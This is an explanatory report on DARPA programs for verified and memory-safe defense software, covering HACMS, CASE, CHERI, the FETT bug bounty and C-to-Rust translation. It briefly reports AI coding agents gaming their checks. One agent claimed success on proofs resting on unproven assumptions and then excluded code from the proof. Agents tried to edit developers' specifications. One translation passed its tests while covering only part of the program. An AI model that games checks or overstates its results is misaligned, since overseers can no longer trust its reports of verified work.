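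The red team also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the design relied on a poor model of how quickly the vehicle could slow down. In an invented example, a vehicle travels at 10 meters per second, and the model assumes that it brakes at a constant 5 meters per second squared. Its stopping distance is *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is speed and *a* is deceleration, which gives 10 meters. Under that assumption, a controller that always brakes 10 meters before an obstacle is provably safe. If the real vehicle can manage only 2.5 meters per second squared, it needs 20 meters to stop and hits the obstacle at about 7 meters per second. Even when the proof is correct and the code has no bugs, an attacker can cause a crash by creating a situation in which the difference between the model and the vehicle matters.

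The second category is communications. Early in the program, DARPA and its teams decided to leave many aspects of communications security out of scope, and Draper Laboratory calls the resulting vulnerabilities unsurprising. They still matter when interpreting the other results, because a real attacker could exploit them. Both aircraft depended heavily on telling genuine commands from false ones, and the argument for the quadcopter's security assumed the cryptography was sound.

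The third is misuse of the tools. Each HACMS tool had been verified for particular uses, and non-experts could not always tell which ones. They might build an insecure system because they believed they had a guarantee when they did not. This is a problem because the program wanted ordinary engineers to take over its methods, and the Ground Team had designed its tools specifically so that non-experts could combine verified and unverified software. Boeing's engineers did most of the work on the helicopter successfully, but they had help from the researchers who made the tools.

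Draper Laboratory's public summary does not say how many vulnerabilities remained, how serious they were, or which air vehicle crossed its geofence, leaving those details to separate assessment reports on the vehicles. Without them, the summary is hard to reconcile with the statement by Cofer and colleagues that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft, which included the geofence. Perhaps Cofer and colleagues did not count a geofence violation as a vulnerability if the software had behaved as specified. Fisher and colleagues report that neither of the attacks staged at the end of Phase 3 could push the helicopter out of its permitted area. That result does not rule out another attack that would work, so an open-ended search provides better evidence of security than a demonstration.

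There is less disagreement about the kinds of flaw the program set out to remove. Cofer and colleagues quote a passage from the red team's final report that found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the final verified components. Memory problems had helped the red team compromise the original helicopter within an hour. DARPA's claim holds up if "hacked" means taking over the re-engineered aircraft through these three kinds of software flaw, since no published account describes anyone doing so. The claim misleads readers if they take it to mean that the testers had nothing left to report at the end of the program.

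### Valid commands that do harm

Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) argue in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* that HACMS did not consider how trusted, apparently harmless commands could make a drone fail. They call the deliberate use of such commands a stealthy attack. The command is well formed, authenticated and allowed by the communication protocol, but it damages the aircraft under the conditions at the time.

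The simplest example is an order to open a drone's parachute while the drone is climbing. The manual for ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, says that the parachute should open only under certain conditions, including that the drone is not gaining height. Earlier researchers had shown that the software did not enforce these conditions. In another example, every control setting is within its permitted range, but the combination makes the drone unstable. In a third, the drone follows route points left over from an earlier mission that the pilot thinks are gone. In at least one reported incident, this happened by accident.

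HACMS promised only that its quadcopter would drop malformed or unauthenticated messages and eventually act on all others that reached it. The second promise means that the quadcopter will carry out even a harmful command if it comes from an authorized source, including an operator's ground station that an attacker has taken over.

Amorim and colleagues are therefore right that the HACMS guarantees do not cover stealthy attacks. They are less fair in suggesting that the program had overlooked the problem, because Cofer and colleagues openly accepted it when they chose to trust every command from an authorized user. The final aircraft also had one safeguard that applied no matter who sent a command, a geofence that limited where the aircraft could go but not what else an operator could tell it to do. Amorim and colleagues based their criticism on the HACMS design. They worked with ArduPilot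 and PX4, another popular autopilot, and did not attack a HACMS vehicle.

The proposed remedy is to add a monitor called DATUM to a HACMS-style design. Engineers write rules for the order of commands, their allowed values and the conditions under which they are acceptable. DATUM checks every command against these rules before the flight software receives it. The monitor works only if commands cannot bypass it, so seL4 keeps the drone's network software in a separate partition to prevent an attacker who controls that software from redirecting commands around the monitor. The combination is meant to withstand an attacker who controls both the ground station and part of the drone's software, but not the flight software.

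In simulation, the monitor detected all three attacks described above. Isolating the network software raised the average message delay from 1.0 to 6.7 milliseconds on PX4 and from 3.4 to 3.8 milliseconds on ArduPilot. The monitor added only about a quarter of a millisecond in each case. The test resembles the staged flights more than the open-ended assessments, because the researchers wrote rules for three known attacks and confirmed that the rules detected them.

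Like the geofence and the braking model, the rules are a specification that can be wrong. Amorim and colleagues point out that a skilled operator might break the rules by opening a parachute to slow a drone and avoid a head-on crash. A monitor that blocks this command from an attacker would also block it from the operator. Cofer and colleagues gave much the same reason for not restricting authorized users. Engineers can loosen the rules for expert pilots, but then an attacker who takes over an expert's ground station has the same freedom.

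## Later programs to bring verification into ordinary defense engineering

HACMS produced methods that worked, but few defense engineers could use them without help from the researchers who made them. CASE, announced in 2017, therefore tried to build that expertise into a design tool. PROVERS, announced in 2023, tries to fit proofs into how product engineers already build and test code. Since 2025, DARPA has also helped pay to apply its tools to weapons already in service, partly to find out what that costs.

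### CASE and ready-made defenses

For CASE, Collins Aerospace and its partners built the BriefCASE toolset. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works on a surveillance drone. The engineer starts with an AADL model of the mission computer, which has four components: a radio, an old mission planner that needs Linux, a program that divides flight plans into segments, and a link to the flight computer. Analysis tools then search the model for weaknesses. On the drone, they identified the ground station and the planner as the main sources of attack, which led to seven new security requirements. The engineer can reject a proposed requirement but must record why.

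To meet a requirement, the engineer picks a change from a menu and the tool alters the design. The tool can add a filter that passes only well-formed messages, add a monitor that raises an alert, or move old software into a virtual machine. It can also add remote attestation, which checks what software another computer is running before its messages are accepted. Under HACMS, the drone had accepted every command from an authorized ground station. With attestation, it can refuse commands from a station that an attacker has taken over, if the takeover changed something the check measures.

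The engineer writes a contract for a filter. BriefCASE generates the filter from the contract and proves that the filter matches it, down to the machine code. It also adds claims to the assurance case, for example that no path through the system bypasses the filter. If a later change to the design opens such a path, the claim fails. Most of the HACMS build tool was unverified, but BriefCASE proves that the generated configuration contains every connection in the model and no others.

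The more important test was whether ordinary engineers could use the tools. Collins gave them to developers of the cockpit electronics for the CH-47F, an Army transport helicopter. These developers had no experience with formal methods but did most of the work on a gateway that connects wireless tablets to the cockpit network. They finished on time and within budget, in a laboratory that reproduces the helicopter's systems.

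They still needed the researchers' help to write the contracts, and they had to write some networking components by hand because commercial networking technology was too complex for the tools to generate them. The complex monitors needed more processing time than expected, and nobody had updated the seL4 proofs for the helicopter's processor. Cofer and colleagues report that the drone withstood various attacks, but they don't describe an independent red team.

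### INSPECTA and the unmodified mission software

Collins also leads INSPECTA, one of the PROVERS teams. Hardin (2025), in *Automated SysML v2 System Model to Memory-Safe Language Code Generation*, explains how the team extended the CASE approach from the design to the code. Engineers can now write the model in SysML v2, which the major tool vendors support. They attach a contract to each component, and a tool generates a Rust skeleton of the component that includes the same contract. An engineer fills in the code, and the Verus verifier tries to prove automatically that it meets the contract.

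As in HACMS, AGREE checks that the contracts fit together. Suppose one component guarantees an output below 18 whenever its input is below 10, and the next component assumes an input below 20 and guarantees an output below 38. Since 18 is less than 20, any input below 10 to the first component leads to an output below 38 from the second, and nobody has to examine the two programs together. If an engineer later relaxes the first guarantee to an output below 25, the check fails.

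The team is applying these tools to RapidEdge, Collins software that lets several drones carry out a mission together with little help from an operator. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reports that RapidEdge ran unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4, completed a surveillance mission with several simulated drones, and behaved as it had in an earlier flight demonstration.

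The demonstration used a development board instead of the flight computer. RapidEdge needs several processor cores, but seL4's multicore support was unfinished, so two RapidEdge applications ran elsewhere in the simulation. The result resembles the first step of the HACMS helicopter retrofit, which added no security by itself. Cofer does count one immediate benefit, that the virtual machine has only a single interface for an attacker to try. Later phases were to add a firewall, a network guard and a monitor for suspicious behavior.

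Some of the supporting work had advanced by 2026, according to abstracts for the seL4 Summit (2026), the kernel community's conference. The verification company Proofcraft extended seL4's security proofs to 64-bit Arm processors, including the virtual processors that a guest system such as Linux runs on. The HACMS aircraft had flown without security proofs for virtual processors. Galois used a tool that matured during PROVERS to verify an Ethernet driver for a deployed system, but replaced the calls to seL4 with stand-ins that had minimal specifications.

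No red-team result for INSPECTA appears to be public. The closest recent result comes from another DARPA program, Assured Micropatching, which repairs software whose source code is no longer available. *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025) reports that a red team could hack an Army MRZR vehicle but could not make it do anything its operator had not approved. The paper doesn't specify what access the attackers had or how long they tried, so its result is much weaker evidence than the six-week HACMS assessments.

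### The MQ-9 and a ladder of assurance

Through its Resilient Software Systems Capstone, DARPA works with each of the armed services on systems already in operation. According to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025), each project lasts about 24 months and measures the gain in resilience along with the cost, time and expertise required. The results will go into a guide for other programs.

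The Air Force went first, in June 2025, with the MQ-9 Reaper drone. A typical software upgrade on an older weapon can require 12 to 18 months of testing. DARPA's tools analyze existing source code during development, and the Air Force hopes they will find problems earlier and produce some of the evidence that certifiers need. The Air Force chose the MQ-9 because the technical and cultural barriers were lower than elsewhere. That improves the chance of success, but it also makes a success weaker evidence that the tools would work on more difficult systems.

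The Navy and NASA are preparing projects, and the Army was considering a line of acquisitions instead of one vehicle. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* also describes a smaller scheme, the Accelerator, which funds 18-month projects with defense contractors. A red team attacks the system before and after the contractor applies the tools. Such comparisons would be valuable because very few have been published for production systems. Offers were due in November 2025, so even a project that started immediately would run until about May 2027.

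At the end of 2026, neither the MQ-9 project nor the Accelerator appears to have published an outcome. Shull (2026), in *Provable Security*, a Pentagon presentation from May 2026, gives 2025 to 2028 as the period for the Capstone projects. It also describes a strategy that the Senate Armed Services Committee ordered, for moving DARPA's formal methods into production. Part of the draft is a ladder that lets a program choose how much assurance to pay for:

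| Level | What the contractor delivers | Goal in plain words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Description of the architecture, extracted automatically | Accurate building plans |
| 2 | Descriptions of all valid inputs at every interface | Lock all the doors |
| 3 | Certificate of memory safety | No data corruption or leakage |
| 4 | Models, with proofs of stated properties | Models relevant to the mission |
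| 5 | Specification of correct behavior, with proofs of security against a threat model | Proven security |

Every level sets a requirement that a contract can specify and an official can check. The plain-language goal for level 3 overstates the protection, though, because memory safety alone does not prevent every leak. The levels were still a proposal, and in the same month DARPA asked industry for ideas about graded levels of resilience in its *RFI* (2026).

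### What proofs cost with AI

At 20 person-years for roughly 10,000 lines of code, seL4 cost a person-year for every 500 lines. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* argues that larger programs cost more per line. In the limited data available, effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof, and the length of the proof grows with the square of the length of the specification. The specification grows in proportion to the code. With seL4 as the reference point, verifying *n* lines would take

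*E*(*n*) = 20 × (*n* / 10,000)² person-years.

By this formula, a program of 100,000 lines needs 2,000 person-years. If engineers can divide it into ten isolated parts of 10,000 lines each and verify them separately, the total falls to 10 × 20 = 200 person-years, plus the work of showing that the parts are secure together.

According to the essay, AI would most plausibly speed up verification by a factor of 3 to 10 over the next few years. At least one project has already done better. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines. The formula predicts about nine person-years, but the project took 102 days, including the time to build its proof framework. If both authors worked on nothing else, that is a little over half a person-year, about a sixteenth of the prediction.

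The xv6 proof covers the compiled machine code and allows for eight processor cores running at once, while the multicore version of seL4 had no proof. One of the xv6 theorems shows that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of a list of error messages. But the xv6 proof does not show that the system will ever respond, or that one program cannot learn another's data. The seL4 proofs do rule out such leaks, except those through timing.

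AI can also help repair proofs after the code changes. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes a verified garbage collector, a program that reclaims unused memory. Adding support for data that can change after it is created had made a central assumption of the old proof false, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex helped repair the affected parts.

Success rates on individual proofs vary with the difficulty of the task:

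- On single functions in Rust, *Towards Repository-Level Program Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) credits a system called AutoVerus with 91%.
- On theorems from the seL4 proofs, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports 51.67% for a model small enough to run locally.
- Also on seL4, Wizwand's *Automated Theorem Proving on seL4*, an online table of results, lists 77.6% for a system called Stepwise in March 2026. Sledgehammer, a conventional tool without a language model, reached 40.3%.

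The seL4 figures are hard to compare. An earlier system, Selene, scored 27.06% on its own sample of 340 theorems but only 5.6% in Wizwand's table. These tests also supply statements that people have already proved, whereas in a new project someone has to work out what to prove.

### The costs that remain

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote and verified about 76,000 lines of security software under a human supervisor who wrote no code or proofs. Supervising the work on one encryption scheme took about six hours, while a junior developer had needed six weeks for comparable work. This reduced human labor by a factor of 40, or about 20 with review and preparation included, but both figures come from a single comparison. For most of the software, the agents proved only that it runs without errors such as overflows, not that it computes the right result.

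The remaining mistakes were mostly in the specifications. The agent's code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, combined two inputs to an encryption key in the wrong order. Every proof succeeded because no specification covered the order. The error became apparent when the program could not exchange encrypted messages with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation. Philipp also caught the agent assuming facts it could not prove and then reporting success. After a rule prohibited this, the agent excluded code from the proof instead.

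AI can draft specifications cheaply. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports an average of $0.62 and 28 minutes per program for writing specifications and checking the code against them. A human team took five months to do similar work on software that reads security certificates, although that was a real project and not a benchmark program. It is harder to know whether a draft is right. *Specula* (2026) found that AI models often leave out important behavior and tend to state the textbook rules for a well-known protocol even where the software deliberately departs from them.

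INSPECTA's own trial shows that AI can need detailed guidance to write contracts. In *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026) asked Codex to turn written requirements for an infant incubator into contracts. After 33 minutes it had not finished a single contract. The team then gave it reusable rules, such as how to translate a sentence of the form "if *A*, then the output shall be *B*". With the rules, it completed more than 40 contracts, and the code passed verification. The second run seems to have used a newer version of the model, which may explain part of the improvement. The incubator is also a standard teaching example.

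Fitting the tools to a real project also takes work. In *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (2026), agents spent considerable effort searching for settings that would build the software, and they tried to change the developers' statements of what the code should do. People designed the layers of the xv6 proof and many of its intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the resulting paper.

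### Why adoption has been slow

Many people in the field blame rules and habits for the slow adoption of verification methods. Mills and colleagues accuse the Pentagon of "learned helplessness" for accepting vulnerable software and patching it later. Shull lists a shortage of trained people, a mistaken belief that the methods are always too expensive, and a lack of policies that reward their use. A panel at the seL4 Summit discussed a related deadlock in which companies won't invest in verification tools without a market, the market won't grow unless authorities require the tools, and the authorities are waiting for the tools to mature.

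Rules can put verified software at a disadvantage. June Andronick, who heads Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation, found that a draft European security standard for operating systems did not mention formal verification. The maker of a verified kernel would still have had to supply evidence weaker than a proof, such as a scan of the source code for memory errors. The drafters have accepted three additions from Andronick that recognize proofs, but the text is not final.

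The other view is that the methods suit only some software. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends concentrating on widely used programs with fewer than 200,000 lines of code. It also notes that verified software can go unused for reasons largely unrelated to procurement. Developers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web traffic, but applications written for the popular OpenSSL library would need rewriting to use it. Martin Dehnel-Wild, whose company Kry10 sells an operating system based on seL4, told the summit that the remaining obstacles are largely the field's own fault, because it promised too much and built tools that are painful to use.

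Procurement explains part of the delay. In CAV's *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)* (2026), Darren Cofer, who leads INSPECTA, notes that large technology companies already use formal methods at scale in production, while defense companies still face barriers. But technology companies can choose software that suits the methods, while a weapons program often has to work with software it inherited. The limit on the size of software that can be verified also looks less firm after the AI proofs of 2026. The need for a precise specification is harder to remove, because easier proofs don't help when nobody can state exactly what the software should do.

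## Preventing memory errors in processors and programming languages

Engineers have to write most specifications anew for each program, but memory safety is the same requirement everywhere. A processor or programming language can therefore enforce it for every program without a separate proof for each. DARPA has funded both approaches. New processors can protect old C code mostly unchanged, but someone has to build and buy them. Switching to a safer language avoids the need for new hardware but requires rewriting the old code.

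### SSITH and its seven classes of weakness

DARPA launched System Security Integration Through Hardware and Firmware (SSITH) in 2017. Firmware is the low-level software built into a device. The agency wanted to get away from "patch and pray", in which vendors fix one flaw at a time and attackers move on to the next. Keith Rebello, who later ran the program, thought patching worked especially badly for small connected devices because there are so many kinds and updating them is expensive, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Darpa Hacks Its Secure Hardware, Fends Off Most Attacks*.

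SSITH took its seven classes of weakness from a public catalog of security flaws:

- Permissions and privileges: a program gains access it should not have.
- Buffer errors: a program reads or writes outside a block of memory.
- Resource management: for example, a program uses memory after handing it back.
- Information leakage: a program reveals data it should keep secret.
- Numeric errors: for example, a sum is too large for its storage and wraps around to a small number.
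- Cryptographic errors: a program uses encryption that is weak or uses it wrongly.
- Code injection: an attacker gets the computer to run data as instructions.

DARPA calls these seven weaknesses hardware vulnerabilities because an ordinary processor carries out the harmful instruction like any other, although many begin as programmers' mistakes. When the program began, the trade publication I-Connect007 reported the agency's reasoning that some 2,800 recorded breaches had used at least one of the weaknesses, and that removing all seven would close more than 40% of the software routes open to intruders. By that estimate, a large share of the routes would still be open.

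The research teams came from companies, universities and nonprofit laboratories. Their designs had little in common beyond the general approach, which DARPA's *System Security Integration Through Hardware and Firmware (SSITH)* describes as restricting the hardware to a set of allowed states and using formal methods to verify the restriction.

### How CHERI stops a write past the end of a list

One of the designs, CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), was older than the program. SRI International and the University of Cambridge began it in 2010, after DARPA asked researchers to rethink hardware and software from scratch. *Secure by Design Principles*, by Machu, Butcher and colleagues, explains how CHERI works.

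On an ordinary processor, a pointer is only a number, the address of a place in memory. Any code that can produce the right number can use that place. CHERI replaces the number with a capability. The idea is the same as in seL4, but seL4's capabilities control access to things like message channels and whole blocks of memory, while CHERI has one for every pointer in a program. Besides the address, a capability contains:

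- bounds, the range of addresses that the pointer may reach
- permissions, such as whether the program may run what it finds there as code
- a type field, which can seal the capability so that nobody can change it or use it to reach memory
- a tag, a single bit that marks the capability as valid.

On a 64-bit RISC-V processor this takes 129 bits. The processor stores the tag separately from the other 128 bits, so software can't write it directly.

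In the earlier example of a list with slots 0 to 9, if each slot holds a 4-byte number and the list starts at address 1000, the list fills addresses 1000 to 1039. These are the bounds of its pointer. A message arrives with slot number 10, and the faulty check lets it through. The program computes the address 1000 + 4 × 10 = 1040 and tries to write there. An ordinary processor overwrites whatever comes after the list. A CHERI processor detects that 1040 is outside the bounds and raises an exception instead of writing. The operating system can then stop the program.

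An attacker can't easily get around this by making a pointer with broader access. A program can derive a valid capability only from another valid one, and can only narrow its bounds and permissions. If it tries to widen them, the result is invalid, and using an invalid or corrupted capability raises an exception.

The bug remains in the program, though, so an attacker who can no longer take control can still crash it repeatedly by sending slot number 10. For most software, a crash is much better than a break-in, but that is not necessarily true for software that has to keep running, such as an autopilot.

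### The FETT bug bounty

From July to October 2020, DARPA paid outsiders to attack the SSITH designs. It called the contest Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT) and ran it with the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service and Synack, a company that organizes security tests by freelance hackers.

The teams built their processors on reprogrammable chips rather than finished ones, and attackers reached them through Amazon's cloud. Each system ran a full set of software, including applications with deliberate flaws that would let an attacker into an unprotected processor. Attackers could also write their own vulnerable program and try to exploit it in a way the design was supposed to prevent.

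DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021) gives the totals:

| | |
|---|---|
| Researchers | more than 580 |
| Hours of attack | more than 13,000 |
| Processor instances | more than 980 |
| Valid vulnerabilities | 10 |
| Rated critical | 7 |
| Rated high | 3 |

Most of the critical vulnerabilities came from interactions between the new hardware, its firmware and the operating system. In one case, Rebello told IEEE Spectrum, a hacker attacked the firmware that monitors security and stole the Linux password authentication manager from a protected enclave, which is meant to be isolated from the rest of the system. The firmware belonged to the trusted computing base, so a flaw there could undo the protection even if the processor worked as designed. DARPA concluded that designers needed verification methods that cover hardware, firmware and software together.

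Most of the reports came from the attackers' own programs rather than the flawed applications that DARPA supplied. Rebello took this as a sign that the defenses worked against common attacks. It is also a reason to take the contest seriously, because attackers who write the vulnerable program control nearly everything about it. The HACMS red team had similar control when it started with administrator rights inside the Linux partition.

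The teams fixed four of the ten vulnerabilities during the contest, and Synack's researchers checked the fixes, according to the press release. DARPA's contest website gives the number as three. DARPA expected the teams to address the rest in the program's final phase or outside the funded work. DARPA (2021) published the test platform and the baseline processors in June, but without the SSITH protections, so outsiders could not use them to repeat the attacks on the protected designs.

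The ten vulnerabilities are also a total for several unrelated designs. Synack's *How I hacked my way to the top*, by one of the participants, lists four:

- Lockheed Martin added a second processor that watches a program for unusual behavior.
- MIT's Sanctum runs programs inside a secure enclave.
- SRI International and Cambridge entered CHERI.
- The University of Michigan entered a design called Morpheus.

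The total works out at roughly 1,300 hours per vulnerability, but that average does not describe CHERI, Morpheus or any other single design, since one design might account for most of the vulnerabilities and another for none. The 980 instances were copies of a handful of systems, so they do not count as 980 different tests. DARPA announced that the contest "proves" that the processors can thwart sophisticated attacks. That claim is too strong, because participants found seven critical flaws, although the result is encouraging for prototypes.

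### Morello and the British program

CHERI got much further in Britain than the other designs did anywhere. Arm, the British company whose processor designs are in most phones, had worked with the CHERI researchers since 2014 with DARPA's support. In 2019 the British government started Digital Security by Design, a program to test whether the idea would work on a modern commercial processor. The program began with £70 million of public money, and the government had added £13.5 million by the time it ended in 2025. By then UKRI, the public research funder that managed the program, counted £270 million of industry investment.

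The main product was Morello, an experimental Arm processor and circuit board with CHERI built in. Arm based it on the Neoverse N1, a high-end multicore design, according to Light Blue Touchpaper (2019), a blog by security researchers at Cambridge. The boards shipped in 2022 and let researchers run large existing programs at realistic speeds, which had been much harder on the reprogrammable chips used in earlier prototypes.

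UKRI (2025) cites theoretical studies in which CHERI could have prevented around two-thirds of the vulnerabilities that led to past security patches. This is plausible because a similar share of vulnerabilities involves memory errors. But the studies used flaws already found on ordinary computers, so they could not measure how attackers would change their methods if CHERI became common. The share may also be lower in operating system kernels, where code must follow many rules that bounds and permissions cannot express, such as the order in which two tasks may use the same data.

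More recently, an AI model found a flaw in FreeBSD, a widely used operating system. Davis (2026) reports in *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* that CHERI's memory protection mitigates it. Davis works for Capabilities Limited, which two of CHERI's leading proponents run, but the case is still useful because nobody chose the flaw with CHERI in mind.

Machu and colleagues, writing for the software company AdaCore, planted memory errors in small functions and fuzzed the functions on a Morello board and on an ordinary PC with AddressSanitizer, a standard tool that puts guard regions around each object in memory. AddressSanitizer doesn't detect a faulty write that skips over the guard region and lands in another object. Morello detected these writes because it checks every access against the pointer's own bounds.

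Moving software to CHERI takes work even when it succeeds, because some C programs assume that a pointer is the same size as an ordinary integer, and programmers have to find and change that code. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025), which describes a multi-team evaluation for defense software, presents CHERI's appeal as more assurance for little more work than rebuilding the software, but also considers what blocked the teams and which new risks CHERI introduces. Engineers can reduce the work by using a hybrid mode, which protects only selected parts of a program and leaves the rest as it was.

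Larger pointers also take up more memory. Suppose each entry in a data structure contains an 8-byte number and an 8-byte pointer to the next entry, for a total of 16 bytes. With CHERI, the pointer alone takes 16 bytes, so each entry needs at least 24, and the processor has to move more data to do the same work. A long table of plain numbers hardly grows, so the overhead depends heavily on the program.

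In 2026 few people could buy a computer with CHERI. Machu and colleagues describe adoption as "at a very early stage", with limited hardware available, and Morello was only a prototype. Chipmakers can start from CHERIoT, a small CHERI processor core that Microsoft published in 2023, according to Watson (2024), one of CHERI's designers. The British government has moved on to paying for deployment. Ravishankar (2026) reports in *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme* that a program that began in July 2025 assessed seven sectors, identified 25 high-risk subsystems and shortlisted six near-term uses. The program separates uses where the technology is ready from those where someone could deploy it.

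Apple's iPhone 17 and M5 Macs already have a simpler hardware protection called memory tagging, according to Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*. The processor gives each block of memory and each pointer a 4-bit tag and halts the program if the tags don't match. Four bits allow only 16 values, so with random tags a stray pointer would match the wrong block about one time in 16, whereas CHERI's checks don't depend on chance. Wallach, who manages DARPA's work on translating C, notes that neither kind of hardware protects computers people already own.

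### How Rust refuses a memory error

In Rust, every piece of memory has one owner at a time. Other parts of the program may borrow it, and the compiler tracks how long each borrow lasts. If a program tries to read a message after a function has taken ownership of it and released its memory, the compiler rejects the program before it can run.

The compiler can't reject every memory error in advance, because the slot number in a future message isn't available when the program is compiled. Rust therefore checks the number while the program runs. Much as with CHERI, an invalid number halts the program instead of letting an attacker break in.

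The HACMS quadcopter had already shown that a team could write new flight software in a memory-safe language, Ivory. The best evidence at a larger scale comes from Google's Android. Machu and colleagues note that after Google moved new development toward memory-safe languages, the share of Android's vulnerabilities that came from memory errors fell from 76% to 24% in six years. Google did this mostly without rewriting old code. Wallach quotes an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of old code would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line.

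### Translating C automatically

DARPA announced its Translating All C to Rust (TRACTOR) program in July 2024, and six teams started work in June 2025. The program aims to automatically translate old C code into Rust that matches the quality of a skilled Rust developer's code. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports that a group of four universities received $5 million for its part. The teams' methods range from mostly machine learning to mostly conventional program analysis. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* combines the two, using program analysis to guide a language model and check its output.

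Translating a program into Rust does not by itself make it safe. Rust's "unsafe" keyword marks code where the programmer, not the compiler, is responsible for memory safety. C2Rust, an older translation tool, uses it heavily. A skilled Rust developer can translate a C "Hello World" program into three lines of Rust, but C2Rust's version takes 11 and relies on unsafe code. In *ORBIT*, Farrukh, Palit and colleagues (2026) found that on average almost 70% of the lines in C2Rust's output were unsafe.

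Wallach gives an example in which a language model did much better. A short C program copies the password the user types into an eight-byte buffer and then compares it with the correct one. A long enough input runs past the buffer and overwrites the variable that records whether the login succeeded, so an attacker can log in without the password. Google's Gemini removed the flaw by translating the program into Rust that compares the text directly, without a fixed buffer.

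Even the correct password is too long for that buffer. It has eight characters, and C adds a zero byte to mark the end of the text, which makes nine bytes. On an ordinary computer, the extra byte may do no harm and the user logs in normally. A CHERI processor that enforced the exact bounds would stop the program, so rebuilding it for CHERI would lock out the legitimate user until somebody fixed the code. A translator instead has to decide which of the old program's behaviors are bugs to remove and which ones people rely on.

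### How DARPA judges the translations

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research center that works for the US government, evaluates the teams' tools. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes four criteria.

The first requirement is correctness, meaning that the Rust program must produce the same output, error messages and return codes as the C program on a set of test inputs. The teams can study some of the test programs for six months before an evaluation, but the laboratory keeps others hidden. Okhravi and colleagues say that these tests do not prove that the two programs are equivalent.

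Memory errors complicate the comparison. When a C program writes past the end of an array, the C standard allows any result, so there is no correct output to match. The laboratory uses the compiled C program's actual behavior as the reference, but for now it excludes inputs known to trigger such errors from automatic scoring and assesses them informally. The automatic correctness score therefore covers the inputs that motivated the government program only indirectly. Okhravi and colleagues aren't sure what a translator should do with these inputs, but they consider silently changing the code's behavior the most dangerous choice.

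To measure safety, the laboratory counts the operations that require the unsafe keyword, regardless of whether a whole block is marked unsafe. The count can't show whether each operation was necessary, so people have to read the code to find out. One team's tool had produced a safe function and an unsafe wrapper that was supposed to call it, but the wrapper performed the whole task without calling the safe function.

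The other criteria are performance and style. Reviewers score style from 1 to 5 on six aspects, such as error handling and documentation. Style matters because people will have to maintain the translated code for years. Automatic style checks help, but translation tools can turn off the warnings in the code they write, and some did so for whole projects.

The test programs get harder over time. The first set has almost no features that are difficult to express in Rust, and it leaves out programs that request memory while running. The second set includes such programs, as well as code with several pointers to the same changeable data, which Rust's ownership rules normally forbid. There are also larger projects. The biggest, at around 100,000 lines, is a modified version of libgit2, a version-control library.

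### What the evaluations found

ORBIT quotes the laboratory's results on the first set of 150 programs, which were the easy ones. The six teams' tools had an average pass rate of 82.2%, ranging from 48.0% to 98.7%. If the rates count whole programs, the best tool failed on two and the worst on 78. Wallach said in 2026 that it was too early to call anyone a winner.

Farrukh and colleagues then tried their own tool, also called ORBIT, on 13 of the programs that had given the teams the most trouble. It passed nine. Some of the failures were unrelated to memory. In one program, C calculates with 64-bit precision and then rounds the result to 32 bits, while the Rust function that ORBIT chose uses 32 bits throughout, so a few answers differed slightly. In another, the C function for printing text stops at the first zero byte, but its Rust replacement prints everything.

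The same work shows why a translator's reported success needs to be checked. When the researchers gave an AI coding agent a program of about 1,200 lines and no further structure, the agent's translation compiled and passed its tests. But the translation covered only 64.4% of the functions, and the agent had translated 3% of the original tests.

Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, checked the published output of 11 research translators by running the C and the Rust on the same inputs. All 11 had released faulty translations. There were 160 defects, 93 of which gave wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs. These are published research systems, so the count isn't a score for DARPA's six teams, but several of the mistakes would be hard to spot in any project:

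- The standard program "tail" can print the last few bytes of a file or the last few lines. In one translation, a request for three bytes printed three lines.
- A function should add only the first *n* characters of a text to a buffer. The translation ignored *n* and added all of them.
- A function should compute *n*(2*n* − 1). The translation computed *n*², so for *n* = 3 it returned 9 instead of 15.

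The translators' own checks had accepted 86 faulty translations. For 81 of them, the published check had never compared the two programs on an input that would have revealed the fault. One of the checks for the function in the last example used a model checker, but the test covered only *n* = 0 and *n* = 1, where both formulas give the same answer. A setup error also kept the test from reaching the line that compared the results. Hassnain's tests missed bugs too, catching between 20% and 91% of those that Hassnain planted to measure them, so the true number of defects is probably higher.

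*Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) found that human translations were better than automatic ones on the most important safety measures but were often hard to read and poorly documented. No automatic method was best on every measure. Wallach thinks that translating a program is easier than producing evidence that the translation is equivalent to the original. The owners of a working C program will want good reasons to abandon it, and many old programs lack thorough tests.

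### What memory safety leaves open

Wallach expects that rewriting all C and C++ code in safe Rust would eliminate buffer overflows, the use of released memory, and errors in which a program treats one type of data as another. Attacks such as Meltdown and Spectre would still work, even if the program's source code were entirely correct, because they recover secrets from the timing of operations that a processor starts before determining whether they are needed.

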